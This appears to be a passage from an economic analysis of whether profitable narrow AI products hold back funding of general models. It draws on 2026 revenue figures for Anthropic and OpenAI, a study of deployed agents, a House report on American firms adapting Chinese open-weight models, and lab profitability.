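Sales of general models have grown rapidly. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's was $10 billion, about 2.6 times as much as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). These figures overstate the gap between the two companies, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

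Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by the token and a smaller share from subscriptions, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026). OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and earns about half its revenue from businesses. It also sells advertising, which in August was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

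These figures show that people pay for general models, but not how much they value the models' breadth. A law firm that pays Anthropic by the token may use Claude only to review contracts. Finding out how much firms value breadth requires looking at what they build.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents that organisations were using or trying out, and on survey answers about 86 deployed systems. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, and 14 did no further training. Most of their products were still narrow. In 16 cases, the builders had fixed the order of the steps in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks.

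The teams said they used large general models unchanged because an agent cost almost nothing to run compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. Fine-tuning also took a lot of work, which they would have had to repeat whenever they switched to a newer model. In the break-even example, a firm that has to spend the $100,000 every six months needs 14 million requests a year for each task.

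Some teams had reason to adapt a model or run their own. One had so many requests that a closed model would have cost too much, and others could not share sensitive data. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time also trained their models further. Of the 22 survey respondents who said how many models they used, 59% used more than one. Some combined models to save money, but others had to keep old models running because the instructions they had written for them did not work properly on new ones.

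The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks, most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas, and the data are from April to November 2025. Companies that sell models or chips, including Google, Amazon and Intel, helped fund the research. Even so, the teams' choices differ from the advice in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025). That survey of technical work recommends small models by default and large ones only for the hardest cases.

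### American firms and Chinese models

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on American firms that adapt Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairmen of that committee and the House select committee on China had spent seven months investigating the travel company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that firms choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

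Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If each exchange were the size of a request in the break-even example, handling the exchanges would cost about $438,000 a year with a frontier model and about $18,000 with a small one. The saving would pay for a $100,000 adaptation of the small model in about three months.

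Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere's customers learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Composer 2 is a specialised product, but much of its general ability came from Moonshot's training.

DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it spent at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. It could stop using most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was part of a larger system might take six months. If most firms can switch that easily, developers of open models will find it hard to raise prices.

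The chairmen chose firms already known or suspected to use Chinese models, so their cases do not show how common the practice is. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which gives them a reason to stress how widely firms use them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports more broadly that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over a year. But downloads do not show how much the models are used, because some people never use a model they download, while others use one copy for millions of requests.

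The investigation shows how a buyer's costs can differ from society's. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. The chairmen say those developers make heavy losses and get help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. American security agencies also accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the agencies are right, American developers have unwillingly paid for part of the general training that Airbnb and DoorDash use for free.

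This may not last. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and China has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Firms can keep running the versions they have already downloaded, but they may have to pay for better ones.

### Chinese engineers and specialised start-ups

More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's largest internet companies in the year to November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which relays a report from the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. A recruiter linked the departures to slower development of general models and rapid growth in applications, and thought only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford to spend heavily on pretraining.

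Several of those who left founded companies that make products for particular uses. Chen Mian, who had run the commercial side of the video editor CapCut, started a company that generates media content. Wu Tian, a vice president of the search company Baidu, went to lead AI research at the heavy machinery maker Sany.

Many others joined rival developers of general models. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's foundation-model team. About 30 of them went to Tencent, and a smaller group went to Alibaba. Some of the new start-ups are not clearly narrow either. Qi Junyuan left ByteDance to found one whose agent works across many applications.

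When several open models already exist, founders have a good reason to adapt one instead of spending heavily to train another, even if general models are profitable. The move to applications therefore fits the break-even rule and is not evidence that companies will stop paying for general training. Headhunters also have an interest in describing a lively market, and ChinaTechNews doesn't report how many people moved to each kind of employer.

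### Forecasts about funding

Spending on general AI has grown enormously even as firms have found narrow uses for AI, which suggests that profitable narrow products have not held it back. One reason is that many narrow products, including most of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied, bring in revenue for the developers of general models.

A commenter on harsimony's 2022 post thought a laboratory would be less likely to spend $1 billion on AGI than $100 million, but was assuming that the $100 million models had failed to make money. harsimony agreed that developers would push AI beyond what was directly useful but expected dangerous abilities to take longer to arrive.

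Developers have since spent far more than $1 billion, though across many projects. Anthropic's computing alone cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including use by customers. This spending does not refute the commenter's forecast, because the earlier models succeeded commercially.

Investors on an older panel in Prague predicted that governments would have to fund AGI before private investors would, according to Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*. The investors wanted their money back within five to ten years and thought AGI was too far off for that. One panellist said the uncertainty would deter even companies as large as Google and IBM. They preferred that governments invest through private fund managers like themselves.

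Private investors have provided most of the funding for the leading American laboratories. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026, Mowshowitz calculates. Laboratories found that they could sell general systems well short of AGI, whereas the panel had assumed that investors would earn nothing until AGI arrived. People who invested in Anthropic in early 2025 had large paper gains by mid-2026. The panellist Marian Gazdik was more accurate when he said that investors "always wait for the first big move" and then follow one another. The panel's prediction about governments has held up better in China, where state funds support the main developers.

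Narrow products could still hold back general AI if most firms adapt free models, as Airbnb and DoorDash do, because the developers who pay for general training may then earn too little to fund the next model. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, Nolan reports, and competitors' lower prices may be part of the reason. Its revenue still grew by 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter.

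### Whether the spending has earned a profit

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Without a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. The company's own adjusted profit, 15% of revenue, also excludes pay in shares. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

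Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year and still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. By this measure, the company has yet to earn back roughly $10 billion of its investors' money.

OpenAI is much further from making a profit. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it spent just over $2 for every dollar it earned. That ratio was better than in the previous quarter, when it lost $10.1 billion on revenue of about $6.7 billion.

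A laboratory can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. Suppose it spends $5 billion on a model that earns $8 billion the next year, after running costs. If it spends $10 billion on a successor that same year, its accounts show a loss of $2 billion, although the first model earned $3 billion more than it cost. The plan works only if the successor earns more than $10 billion and each larger model after it also earns more than it cost.

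Anthropic has already committed to a plan of this kind. Its contracts and leases require it to pay about $447.5 billion before 2031, or roughly $105 billion a year. Its revenue is $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.
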